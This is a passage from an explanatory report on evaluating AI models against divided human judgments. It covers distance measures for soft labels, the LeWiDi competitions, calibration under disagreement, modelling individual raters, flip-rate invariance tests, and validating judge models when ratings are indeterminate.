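Some researchers report the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) does so for a dataset that many later studies use. In this example the square root is 0.155, more than six times the divergence itself, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

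**Manhattan distance** adds up the absolute differences:

Σ |*h* − *m*| = |0.6 − 0.8| + |0.4 − 0.2| = 0.4

It ranges from 0 to 2. Half its value, 0.2 here, is the share of probability the model put on the wrong answer, so it is the easiest of the five to interpret.

**Wasserstein distance** is for answers that have an order, such as a five-point scale from "certainly may walk on" to "certainly must stop". It is the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where each bit of probability moved is multiplied by the number of steps it moves. The distance is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 if the two groups of raters chose neighbouring points on the scale, and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 if they chose opposite ends. The Manhattan distance would be 0.4 either way, because it doesn't depend on how far apart the answers are.

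**Soft F1** adapts the ordinary F1 score. *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall* (2023) took an early route to it through fuzzy sets, in which an item can belong to a category to a degree. For each answer, the overlap between the two distributions counts as correct, any probability above the human share as a false alarm, and any shortfall as a miss. The overlap here is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, the model overshoots by 0.2 on "must stop", and it falls short by 0.2 on "may walk on":

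2 × 0.8 / (2 × 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.8

The table gives all five for four different predictions, treating the two answers as neighbours for the Wasserstein distance.

| Model's probability for "must stop" | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.778 | 1.848 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.005 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.143 |
| Manhattan distance | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.78 |
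| Wasserstein distance | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| Soft F1 (higher is better) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.61 |

With only two answers, the last three rows contain the same information. When each rater picks exactly one answer, soft F1 equals 1 minus half the Manhattan distance. This equality fails only when an item can have several labels at once.

That was the situation in the best test so far of which measure to trust. The Melbourne and MBZUAI researchers had practising lawyers compare pairs of outputs on real requests for legal help, where one request can fall under several areas of law. They used these comparisons to rank the training methods, then checked which automatic measure gave the most similar ranking. Soft F1, computed over all items together, did well. MBZUAI reports that a score based on Jensen-Shannon divergence could be misleadingly high, and the arithmetic above suggests why. With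 logarithms to base 2, which make the maximum divergence 1, the divergence for the 0.8 prediction is 0.035. Subtracting that from 1 gives 0.965, which looks excellent even though the model was 20 percentage points off. However, the lawyers' test used a single private dataset, so it is weak evidence about moral cases.

### Why the choice of measure changes the ranking

Cross-entropy was the usual measure for years. According to Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Giulia Rizzi and colleagues showed in 2024 that it has several counterintuitive properties and that Manhattan and Euclidean distance suit yes-or-no questions better, though none of the measures they examined gave a fair comparison when there were more than two answers.

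Under cross-entropy, even a perfect prediction scores above zero when people disagree. On the job interview case it scores 0.673, which looks worse than the 0.511 a model would get for giving only 0.6 to the right answer on a case where everyone agrees. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so if a model assigns zero probability to even one answer that somebody gave, its average score is infinite.

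The first of these doesn't affect comparisons between models, because they all face the same cases and the unavoidable 0.673 is added to every score. The second is partly a matter of taste, since one might reasonably want to penalize a model heavily for assigning no probability to a view held by four people in ten.

Manhattan distance is also flawed, because it can favour a wrong prediction when the panel is small. Suppose 10% of the population dissents on some case and a tester asks five people. The chance that none of them dissents is 59%. A model that correctly predicts 10% dissent will average a Manhattan distance of 0.24 from the panel's votes, while a model that predicts no dissent will average 0.20 and so score better. Cross-entropy would, on average, favour the correct prediction. This matters for invariance tests because their designers mostly choose details that nearly everyone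 would dismiss as irrelevant, so dissent is rare.

Which method scores best can depend on the measure. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (Cui, Huang and Abeynayake, 2026) compared ways of combining several models' predictions, including two versions of its own method (EDO) and an earlier method (WEL). One dataset, HS-Brexit, consists of tweets that six annotators judged to be hate speech or not.

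| Method | F1 against the majority (higher is better) | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | Manhattan distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEL | 0.917 | 0.589 | 0.259 |
| EDO, votes drawn at random | 0.891 | 0.344 | 0.271 |
| EDO, one model per annotator | 0.893 | 0.441 | 0.237 |

Each method comes first on one measure, but some of the gaps are small. WEL's lead in F1 over the third method amounts to four tweets out of 168, and the second method's Manhattan distance varied by about 0.025 between runs. The differences in cross-entropy are much too large to be due to chance.

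Pastor and Oostdijk take such reversals as a sign that the measures assess different things, and recommend reporting several. They also warn that a model can score well on contested cases without telling any cases apart. If it outputs 0.5 for everything, it is only 10 points off on every 60/40 case. To catch this, they check whether a model is less certain on the tweets that divide people than on those that don't, and whether it separates the unanimous yeses from the unanimous noes. A tester who scored models only on contested cases would miss the problem.

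### The LeWiDi competitions

The main public trial of these methods is a series of competitions, Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi), in which organisers release data and teams predict the votes on items they haven't seen. The first, in 2021, combined six text and image datasets, only one of which (on humour) was subjective. More than 100 teams downloaded the data, but few took part. The 2023 edition moved to misogyny, hate speech and offensive language, in English and Arabic, and scored systems on cross-entropy as well as F1. More than 130 groups registered and 30 submitted predictions.

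The third edition, which Leonardelli and colleagues describe, dropped F1 and cross-entropy. It scored predicted distributions by Manhattan distance for unordered answers and Wasserstein distance for scales. A second task, which asked systems to predict each rater's own answer, belongs to a different approach to disagreement. Fifteen teams took part in the third edition. One baseline guessed at random, and the other gave every item the most frequent distribution in the training data.

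| Dataset | What raters judged | Measure | Random baseline | Most frequent baseline | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC | Sarcasm of 7,036 replies, from 1 to 6 | Wasserstein | 1.543 | 1.170 | 0.746 |
| MP | Whether 18,778 online replies were ironic, in nine languages | Manhattan | 0.687 | 0.518 | 0.422 |
| Par | Whether 500 pairs of questions meant the same, from −5 to 5 | Wasserstein | 3.350 | 3.231 | 0.983 |
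| VEN | Inference on 500 pairs of texts, several answers allowed | Manhattan, averaged over labels | 0.676 | 0.595 | 0.233 |

The improvement on irony is modest. Half the Manhattan distance gives the amount of probability a system misplaced, which averaged about 21 percentage points per item for the best system and 26 for a baseline that doesn't read the text. The typical item had only about five raters, so it is hard to say how much better a system could do. Even a model that predicted a 60 to 40 split in the population exactly would differ from a panel of five by 17 points on average.

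The results on the two small datasets look far better, but the same four people annotated every item in both, and the leading systems had access to the raters' written explanations. In all four datasets, every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data. The competition therefore shows that systems can learn the habits of known raters, but not whether they can predict how a new group's judgments would split.

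Opt-ICL, the overall winner, was a language model that its developers had first trained on more than 40 other datasets with a lot of disagreement. But a system built on BERT, a much smaller and older kind of model, had the best average score on the two small datasets.

### Calibration when people disagree

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. An answer normally counts as correct if it agrees with the majority. The standard measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy.

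Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, imagine a model that reproduces the human proportions exactly. On the job interview case, it answers "must stop" with 60% confidence, and the majority agrees. Its most probable answer is always the majority's, so its accuracy is 100%. Its confidence is much lower, and the standard measure counts the difference as an error.

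They measured the effect on ChaosNLI, a dataset by Nie and colleagues with 100 votes on each item. It includes only items on which no more than three of five earlier raters had agreed. Predictions that exactly matched the votes had a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary trained language model that matched the majority only 74% of the time, had an error of 0.14, so it looked better calibrated than the exact match.

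A common fix for overconfident models is temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities less extreme by the same factor. Although it cut RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, the average share of misplaced probability only fell from 26% to 22%. Scaling improved the model's probabilities on the worst items but worsened them on others that it previously had right.

One can defend the standard measure if the user wants to know how likely it is that "must stop" is the majority's view. In that case 60% is too low, because the majority certainly holds that view. But 60% is exactly right if the user wants to know how likely the next person is to say "must stop". Baan and colleagues' objection applies to this second question, which is the natural one to ask when the item has no correct answer. They propose comparing the model's probabilities with the human shares item by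 item, which requires many more votes per item than most datasets contain.

### Language models and divided verdicts

The classifiers above output a distribution directly. A chatbot usually gives one answer, so a researcher has to ask it many times and count the answers, read off the probabilities it assigns to the possible first words, or ask it to state the percentages. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, tried all three on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Asking for percentages did worst, with a Manhattan distance of 0.72 on the Brexit tweets, compared with 0.25 to 0.27 for the other methods. Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, tested four small open models on abusive and hateful language and found that prompts with worked examples often failed to capture the range of human judgments.

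Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared seven open models before and after reasoning on three parts of ChaosNLI. Reasoning brought the models' distributions closer to the human one in 19 of 21 comparisons, even though long reasoning tends to settle on a single conclusion. In one comparison, a Qwen model's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.4% while its Jensen-Shannon divergence improved from 0.093 to 0.080.

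Each model then answered after reading reasoning that another model had written. On one part of the data, the reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy but only about 9% of the variation in divergence. Most of the variation in divergence depended on which model was answering. Reasoning seems to determine a model's first choice, while the balance among the alternatives seems to depend largely on the model's existing tendencies.

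*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the moral cases in invariance tests. The researchers collected posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Models may have seen these posts in training, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one and kept only those it no longer recognised as coming from the forum. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, an average of 32 each. For each dilemma, they asked each model for as many verdicts as people had given, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the share among the human verdicts.

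Across all dilemmas, the GPT models differed from the human share by about 25 percentage points, and a panel of ten models by 22. The models came close to the human share when at least 90% of commenters agreed. Where commenters were almost evenly divided, the gap rose to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the panel, because models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

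Some of this pattern is built into the comparison. A model that always returned the majority's verdict would be 5 points off where 95% of people agree and 45 points off where 55% do, even if it understood both dilemmas equally well. The finding is therefore that models give decisive verdicts on dilemmas that divide people. It is based on models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o-mini, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on commenters from one forum.

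Russo and colleagues also counted the values that people and models appealed to in their explanations. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. When the researchers prompted models with sets of values sampled from human explanations, the panel's gap shrank from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas. The 5-point gap is surprisingly small, because a model that knew the exact split on an evenly divided dilemma and drew 32 verdicts from it at random would still miss by about 7 points on average. The sampled values also came from the same body of comments used for scoring, so the method needs a test on fresh dilemmas.

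If a model did match people in this way, invariance testing would be harder. When a model reproduces a 60/40 split by varying its verdict, its verdicts on two identical copies of the case will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). With a noise floor that high, a tester would need a great many repetitions to detect any effect of a changed detail. A model avoids this problem if it reports the split within a single answer, for example that most people would stop but many would not.

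All of this evidence also concerns labels or verdicts. The Reddit commenters judged whether someone had behaved acceptably, and nobody asked them which details should have counted. As with the Patel family's ritual, a 60/40 split on the verdict is compatible with any value of *q* for the writer's age or income. The measures would carry over easily to judgments of relevance. If 60% of raters say that a patient's dependants should not affect who gets treated, a tester can ask the model the same question and compute any of the five distances between its answers and the raters' 60/40 split. But that would score only what the model says about relevance, so flips would need a separate score.

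## The case for keeping each rater's judgments separate

A soft label records how many raters hold a view about one detail, but not whether the same raters hold the minority view on the next. If a tester asks two panels of ten whether a patient's age, and then a patient's dependants, may affect who gets treated, the soft labels won't show whether the raters in the minority on age are also in the minority on dependants.

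| | Age | Dependants |
|---|---|---|
| Panel A, raters 1–5 | Must not count | Must not count |
| Panel A, raters 6–10 | May count | May count |
| Panel B, raters 1–5 | Must not count | May count |
| Panel B, raters 6–10 | May count | Must not count |

Both panels have the same soft labels, 0.5 to 0.5 on each detail, so no measure of distance between distributions can distinguish them. But half of Panel A would allow both details and half would rule out both, while everyone in Panel B would allow one and rule out the other. If a model flips on both details, five members of Panel A would have no objection, but every member of Panel B would object to one of the flips.

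*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) points out that voting also treats one rater's judgments about different items as independent, although the same values often lie behind them. It gives the example of two sentences that contain the same phrase and go to different raters. If most of the first group finds the phrase offensive and most of the second does not, only the first sentence is labelled hate speech. A benchmark that sends each test pair to a new set of raters could likewise label age irrelevant in one pair and relevant in the next just because different people rated them.

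Recruiting a more varied panel only partly solves the problem. According to *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), perspectivists argue that aggregate labels often misrepresent a population's opinions even when the raters are diverse. Panels A and B could each grow to a thousand people in the same proportions and still produce the same soft labels.

### Weak and strong perspectivism

Some perspectivists accept combining answers in the end. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguished weak from strong perspectivism. In the weak version, researchers collect many labels for each item, or have several experts discuss it, and then reduce the result to one label. In the strong version, they keep all the labels while training or testing a model. By these definitions, Dawid and Skene's method is weakly perspectivist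 and soft-label training is strongly perspectivist.

Others distinguish weak from strong perspectivism by what the model predicts. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which predicts how different audiences react to political images, defines weak perspectivism as predicting a single aggregated label, on the assumption that a correct answer exists, and strong perspectivism as predicting a distribution or a separate answer for each group.

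The 2021 and 2026 definitions disagree about a model that learns each rater's answers separately and then takes a vote among its predictions. It is strong under the 2021 definition because training keeps each rater's labels, but weak under the 2026 definition because the model outputs a single label. The output matters more for an invariance test, since a tester who takes a vote at the last step ends up with one label per pair again. Both definitions count soft labels as strong, so someone who cares about the difference between Panels A and B wants more than strong perspectivism requires.

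### Four ways to model raters

The most direct method gives a model a separate output for each rater. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues use BERT to convert each text into 768 numbers, and a small layer for each rater predicts that rater's label from those numbers. The loss for a text includes only the raters who labelled it, so no rater has to label every text, and all the raters' labels help to train BERT.

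The researchers tried this on hate speech, with 18 raters and 27,665 posts, and on six emotions in Reddit posts, with 82 raters. On all seven tasks, a vote among the predicted answers matched the majority label at least as well as a model trained on majority labels did. The spread of the predictions also tracked disagreement among the raters better than standard uncertainty estimates did. But the method can't predict the answers of anyone outside the training data.

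A second method represents each rater as a short list of numbers, which the model learns during training. The model takes a text and a rater's list and predicts that rater's answer. Xu and Jurgens note that, unlike a separate output for each rater, this method works for thousands of raters with few answers each.

Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, tested a model with very few parameters per rater on 35,108 tweets. Twenty-three trained annotators had marked whether each tweet expressed a virtue or a vice connected with care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity. For each of these five values, the model learned three numbers per rater, which raised or lowered its scores for "virtue", "vice" and "absent". Its average F1 on individual raters' labels rose from 62.6 to 66.8 (out of 100). A full layer for each rater, similar to the design of Mostafazadeh Davani and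 colleagues, raised it to 72.8, with the largest gains on purity and authority.

The small version may have learned little more than how often each rater uses each label. When Ren and colleagues replaced the learned numbers with simple counts of each rater's labels, the model did about as well. The equivalent for relevance would be knowing that someone calls most details irrelevant, which helps predict their answers but doesn't help identify the details they would call relevant.

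The third method, *jury learning*, lets the user decide whose answers count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that takes a text and the composition of a jury, such as how many seats go to raters with a given characteristic. The system repeatedly draws juries of matching raters from the dataset, predicts how each juror would vote, and averages the votes within each jury. It then outputs the median of those averages and shows how the jurors split.

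A jury's composition can decide the outcome. Suppose 80% of parents and 30% of other people say that a patient's dependants may count. Support for that view would average 38% on a jury of twelve with two parents, and 63% on one with eight. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) cites the jury study as evidence that models serve a group badly when the training data under-represent it, and that giving the group more weight may correct this. Jury learning makes that weighting explicit, but the people using it still have to choose it.

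The fourth method groups raters who tend to agree. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, need only the labels and anonymous rater numbers:

1. For each pair of raters, measure how often they agree on the items both have labelled, usually with a correction for chance.
2. Sort the raters into clusters with high internal agreement, usually three.
3. Take a majority vote within each cluster, so that each item has up to three labels.
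4. Train a model to output one label per cluster, and combine these by vote for the final answer.

The test covered 15 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech, most of them in African languages. A vote among models trained on each cluster beat a vote among models of individual raters on 11 of the 15, partly because some raters had labelled too few examples to train a model of their own. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, one of 11 raters supplied 7,982 labels and another 676.

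Clustering also beat ordinary majority-label training on 11 of the 15 datasets, but three of those wins mean little. On those three, the majority-trained model scored almost the same as if it had given every text the most common label, so it had apparently learned nothing. Without those datasets, clustering did better on 8 of 12. A more important limitation for perspectivists is that Belay and colleagues scored the final answers against the majority's labels. Their results show that clustering can help predict those labels, but not that it predicts the minority clusters' labels well.

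### Predicting individual raters

A tester who wants to use each rater's own standard needs accurate predictions for individual raters. The second task in the 2025 LeWiDi competition tested this, and Opt-ICL won it too. The method puts as many of a rater's past answers as will fit into the model's prompt, then has the model predict that rater's next answer (Sorensen and Choi, 2025, *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*). On irony, it was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most frequent label. Its lead was much larger on sarcasm ratings, where its average error was 16% of the scale's range and the baseline's was 24%.

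*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the runner-up, a system that prompted GPT-4o with ten of each rater's past answers. Its predictions reflected some personal habits, such as one rater's preference for the middle of a scale, but it often predicted that everyone would agree where people differed. In one exchange, somebody recalled the days when a person could live on a few small coins, and somebody else replied, "How old are you?" More than half of the raters called the reply ironic, although it looks like a plain question.

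Unlike the competition, *PersEval*, a testing framework by Lo, Casola and colleagues (2025), separates the annotators whose labels train a model from the users whose answers it has to predict. The model may be given a user's traits (such as age group or nationality), a few of the user's past answers, both or neither. The table gives F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model. Tests that used past answers included five per user.

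| What raters judged | Neither | Traits | Past answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 0.529 | 0.484 | 0.546 | 0.547 |
| Hate speech | 0.593 | 0.515 | 0.626 | 0.637 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.556 | – | 0.613 | – |
| Abuse in tweets about Brexit | 0.502 | 0.527 | 0.330 | 0.364 |
| Harm in chatbot conversations | 0.290 | 0.298 | 0.355 | 0.365 |

Raters' past answers improved predictions on four of the five datasets and made them much worse on the Brexit tweets. The Brexit result depends on only six raters. Traits alone made predictions worse on irony and hate speech. When the model already had past answers, adding traits raised the score by 0.001 to 0.034. With another model, Mixtral, adding traits to past answers made almost no difference on three datasets and lowered the score on the Brexit tweets.

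Lo and colleagues also trained an older model, RoBERTa, on the annotators' labels. On the chatbot conversations, its score rose from 0.340 to 0.400 when it was given the annotators' traits, and to 0.434 when it was given a few of their past answers instead. On irony, no version scored higher than the one without personal information.

Demographics also added little in the Opt-ICL experiments. Removing them raised the error on irony from 28.9% to 29.5% and left the sarcasm result unchanged. Removing all but one of the rater's past answers had a larger effect. It raised the irony error to 30.5% and the sarcasm error from 16% to 18.5% of the range. In 2023, Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues added layers for demographic groups to a model with one output per rater and found no significant improvement, according to *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social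 Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025).

Moral verdicts may be harder to predict than irony or sarcasm. Henderson and colleagues tried to predict how individual Reddit users would judge other people's conflicts, using things those users had written elsewhere on the forum. When they compared ways to select that material, choosing five comments similar to the conflict worked best, with 71.4% accuracy. About 70% of all verdicts were "not at fault", so always guessing that would have been almost as accurate.

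### Sparse data and unusual raters

Despite Ren and colleagues' gains, their model with a full layer per rater did substantially worse against aggregated labels than a model trained directly on those labels. They had averaged the model's outputs for all 23 raters into one label, and they attribute the result to the pattern of who labelled which tweets. Each rater had labelled about a seventh of the tweets on average, and some groups of raters had no tweets in common, so the combined label included predictions for people on subjects they had never judged. The same pattern may inflate the results on individual labels, because the model can use a rater's identity to infer something about which tweets that person saw.

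Lowmanstone and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on which raters such models predict well. They ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, hid some of each dataset's ratings and measured the squared error of the predictions for each rater, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. They then compared raters within the same dataset by how often each disagreed with others and how many items each had rated.

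The error was 0.025 higher for each standard deviation of extra disagreement. For yes-or-no predictions on a yes-or-no question, that would mean 2.5 more wrong predictions per hundred. The result held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms. The number of items a person had rated made no significant difference.

That last finding seems to conflict with Opt-ICL's losses when it was given only one past answer. But Lowmanstone and colleagues compared different people who had rated more or less, whereas Sorensen and Choi withheld some of the same people's answers. Sorensen and Choi's comparison is better evidence about what past answers contribute, because prolific raters may differ from others in ways that affect how predictable they are.

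The finding about disagreement is a bigger problem for perspectivists, because majority labels erase the views of raters who often dissent. Some of these raters may be careless, though. Someone who clicks at random will often disagree with others, and no algorithm can predict their answers. The study cannot separate careless raters from those with considered but unpopular opinions, so it doesn't show how badly the models predict the judgments of the second group.

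### A range of flip rates

In an invariance test, a rater's relevance judgments specify which details must not change the verdict. To score a model against one rater, the tester calculates the flip rate only on pairs that differ in a detail the rater considers irrelevant. Doing this for every rater gives a range of flip rates.

A triage benchmark might contain 100 pairs that differ in the patient's age, 100 that differ in the patient's dependants and 100 that differ in the colour of the patient's jacket, which every rater considers irrelevant. Suppose a model flips on 20 of the age pairs, 20 of the dependants pairs and 2 of the jacket pairs. The five strict members of Panel A count all 300 pairs, which gives a flip rate of 14%. The other five count only the jacket pairs, which gives 2%. Each member of Panel B counts the jacket pairs and one of the other two sets, which gives 11%. If a hospital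 would tolerate a flip rate of 5%, the model passes on the judgments of half of Panel A and nobody in Panel B, though the two panels have the same soft labels.

The range of flip rates across raters can mislead, because a rater who lets the AI's answer change in almost every pair will rarely find fault. A 2% flip rate is easier to achieve under that rater's judgments than under those of someone who objects to every change. The tester should therefore report how many pairs each rate covers.

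If a benchmark varies a dozen details, each rater can judge the relevance of every one. But relevance may depend on the case, as it does with Anika's job as a nurse, and then raters have to judge pair by pair. A tester could collect some of those judgments and use a model of the raters to predict the rest. None of the studies above predicts relevance judgments, though, and their results on other questions are discouraging. If the predictions err towards agreement, as GPT-4o's often did, a range built from them will probably be too narrow. The strictest rater on a lenient panel would look more lenient than they are, and the model under test would look safer.

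### Cost, privacy and stereotyping

Keeping judgments separate requires more judgments than voting. Voting with three raters for each of 300 pairs takes 900 judgments, while a panel of ten that judges every pair makes 3,000, and people who answer hundreds of similar questions get tired. Complete panels are still feasible. In the chatbot dataset that Lo and colleagues used, 123 raters each judged all 350 conversations, which makes 43,050 ratings. The judgments also have to be collected only once, because they do not depend on the model under test and can be reused for any number of models. A tester with a complete set doesn't have to train a model of the raters.

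Keeping each rater's judgments separate makes privacy harder to protect, because a long record of someone's moral judgments may reveal a good deal about them even without a name. Basile and colleagues describe an experiment on hate speech in which grouping raters by their labels alone helped identify their social and demographic characteristics. A tester can reduce the risk by publishing the range of flip rates and keeping the specifications private, but other researchers could not then check the scores. The tester can also avoid collecting demographics, as Lowmanstone and colleagues did by choosing algorithms that use only people's ratings.

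Leaving traits out would also remove one route to stereotyping. Some prompts in *PersEval* tell the model "You are a person from Generation X", so it has to rely on whatever it associates with that generation. Xu and Jurgens warn that such predictions can misrepresent the minorities they are meant to include, and that a group's average view need not describe any particular member. Past answers usually predict people's judgments better than traits do, so a tester who has those answers loses little by omitting the traits.

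If the data omits the raters' backgrounds, a tester cannot tell whether the panel lacks, say, anyone who cares for a relative. Jury learning also needs this information to fill its seats. It is less prone to stereotyping than a prompt about Generation X because its jurors are actual raters with their own past answers. But if only three carers rated the data, every seat reserved for carers will go to one of those three.

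## The case for clarifying the question before counting disagreement

Keeping each rater's answers is worthwhile only if the raters answered the same question. Suppose a tester asks three people whether a patient's dependants are relevant to who should go first. One says yes, because somebody will have to look after the children. Another is just as worried about the children but says no, because hospital policy mentions only medical factors. The third says no because he assumes the patient's partner is at home. The soft label will be two to one against relevance, but the raters may disagree only about what the tester wanted to know.

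Wording alone can change people's answers substantially, as it did in the dispute over the Moral Machine. If much of the recorded disagreement comes from the question, soft labels and models of individual raters will preserve the confusion along with the differences in values. A tester could instead find out what the raters disagree about and clarify the question to resolve what disagreement it can, before deciding how to score the rest.

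### The rater's own view or a stated rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of collecting labels. *Descriptive* annotation asks raters for their own beliefs and welcomes differences, as a survey does. *Prescriptive* annotation gives raters one belief, written out as guidelines, and asks them to apply it. In the study by Gibson and colleagues, where one of two patients was a caregiver and the instructions listed only clinical factors, the questions might be:

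- Descriptive: "In your own view, should the hospital let caregiving affect whom it treats first?"
- Prescriptive: "The hospital's rule is that only treatment success, expected health outcome and severity of disease may affect priority. Does the rule allow caregiving to affect it?"

Someone who thinks the rule is heartless could answer yes to the descriptive question and no to the prescriptive one without contradiction. Disagreement on the descriptive question may be a finding about people's values, while disagreement on the prescriptive one means that somebody misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear, so the tester has something to fix. Röttger and colleagues think either approach can be right, depending on what the data are for. They criticize datasets whose creators never chose between the two, because the result is neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of one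 standard.

They illustrated the difference by having 60 annotators, in three groups of 20, label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same "criteria" question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

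Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 73.9%, but these figures imply that annotators would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance, because one answer was much more common than the other.

The group with the short definition is the most instructive for invariance tests. Its question sounded objective, but its members agreed with each other no more than people reporting their personal feelings did, and the tweets that divided one group did not differ systematically from those that divided the other. The members had apparently fallen back on their own views. A tester who asks only whether a detail is "morally irrelevant" should expect a similar result.

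The kappa of 0.78 shows that people can apply detailed guidelines consistently, not that those guidelines are right about hate speech. Writing them also takes a lot of work. Röttger and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderation guidelines, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages. A descriptive survey may need dozens or hundreds of raters per item to give a representative picture of opinion. One toxicity study that Röttger and colleagues cite recruited 641 people and could cover only 15 texts.

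### What a forced choice leaves out

Even when the question is clear, allowing raters only one answer loses information. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for judge models, which are language models that rate other models' outputs instead of people. Developers usually check a judge model against human ratings from a forced choice. But a rater may consider a comment toxic on one reading and harmless on another, and still have to pick one answer. Guerdan and colleagues prefer to collect the *response set*, meaning every answer the rater considers reasonable.

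Their model puts three steps between a rater's opinion and the tester's data:

1. The rater interprets the instructions and arrives at a response set.
2. An error, such as a lapse of attention, may turn it into a different response set.
3. If the format is a forced choice, the rater picks one answer from the set.

In matrix form,

recorded shares = *F* × *E* × *θ*

where *θ* lists the share of raters with each response set, *E* gives the probability that error turns one set into another, and *F* gives the probability of picking each answer from a given set. Differences in interpretation are in *θ*, mistakes in *E* and the effect of having to choose in *F*. The main analysis assumes there are no errors, which leaves only *F* and *θ*.

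Now take two groups of 100 raters who have to say whether a patient's dependants may count.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "should not count" | 0 | 60 |
| Accept only "may count" | 0 | 40 |
| Accept both answers | 100 | 0 |
| Choose "should not count" when they must pick one | 60 | 60 |
| Choose "may count" when they must pick one | 40 | 40 |

The irrelevance share *q* is 0.6 in both groups. In Group B, 60 people would call a flip on this pair a mistake, and the other 40 reject their view. In Group A, everyone thinks a reasonable person could allow the flip, and the 60/40 split only reflects which way people lean when they have to choose.

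More raters won't help to distinguish the groups. The forced-choice share for "should not count" is

*a* + *f* × *b*

where *a* is the share of raters who accept only that answer, *b* is the share who accept both, and *f* is the proportion of those *b* raters who choose it when forced. Group A reaches 0.6 as 0 + 0.6 × 1, and Group B as 0.6 + 0. A group in which 45 accept only "should not count", 25 accept only "may count" and 30 accept both and choose at random also reaches it, as 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.3. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only if the task is *fully specified*, meaning that it tells raters what to do when they find more than one answer reasonable. Otherwise infinitely many combinations fit the same data, so a soft label has this gap however large the panel is.

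We can calculate the share of raters who accept "should not count" if we know one more number, *β*, the probability that someone who chose "may count" would also have accepted "should not count". That share is 0.6 + 0.4*β*, which is 1 for Group A (*β* = 1), 0.6 for Group B (*β* = 0) and 0.75 for the mixed group (*β* = 0.375).

### How validation picks the worse judge

The missing information matters when people and judge models label the same ambiguous comments differently under a forced choice. Suppose people rate 40 of 100 comments harmless, 30 toxic and 30 open to either reading. When forced to choose, they call those last 30 harmless. Judge 1 gives all 100 comments the same ratings as people do, but when forced to choose, it labels the 30 ambiguous ones toxic. Judge 2 rates the ambiguous comments as simply harmless and also misses five of the toxic ones. On forced choices, Judge 1 agrees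 with people 70% of the time and Judge 2 95% of the time, so a developer would pick Judge 2.

Suppose the developer's customer is a platform that wants to remove anything people could reasonably read as toxic. According to the human response sets, the platform should remove 60 of the 100 comments. Judge 1 would remove exactly those 60. Judge 2 would remove 25, and its decisions would match people's on only 65 of the 100.

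Guerdan and colleagues looked for this effect in 11 real rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and relevance, with nine commercial models as judges. The models rated items in both formats. The human data contained only forced choices, so they tried a range of values of *β* for people, based on their estimates for the models. For each measure of agreement, they picked the judge that scored best and checked how well it filtered outputs and estimated how common a property was. Judges picked on forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges picked on response sets. In an example from the project's code repository, the best judge, o3-mini, came fourth under forced choice.

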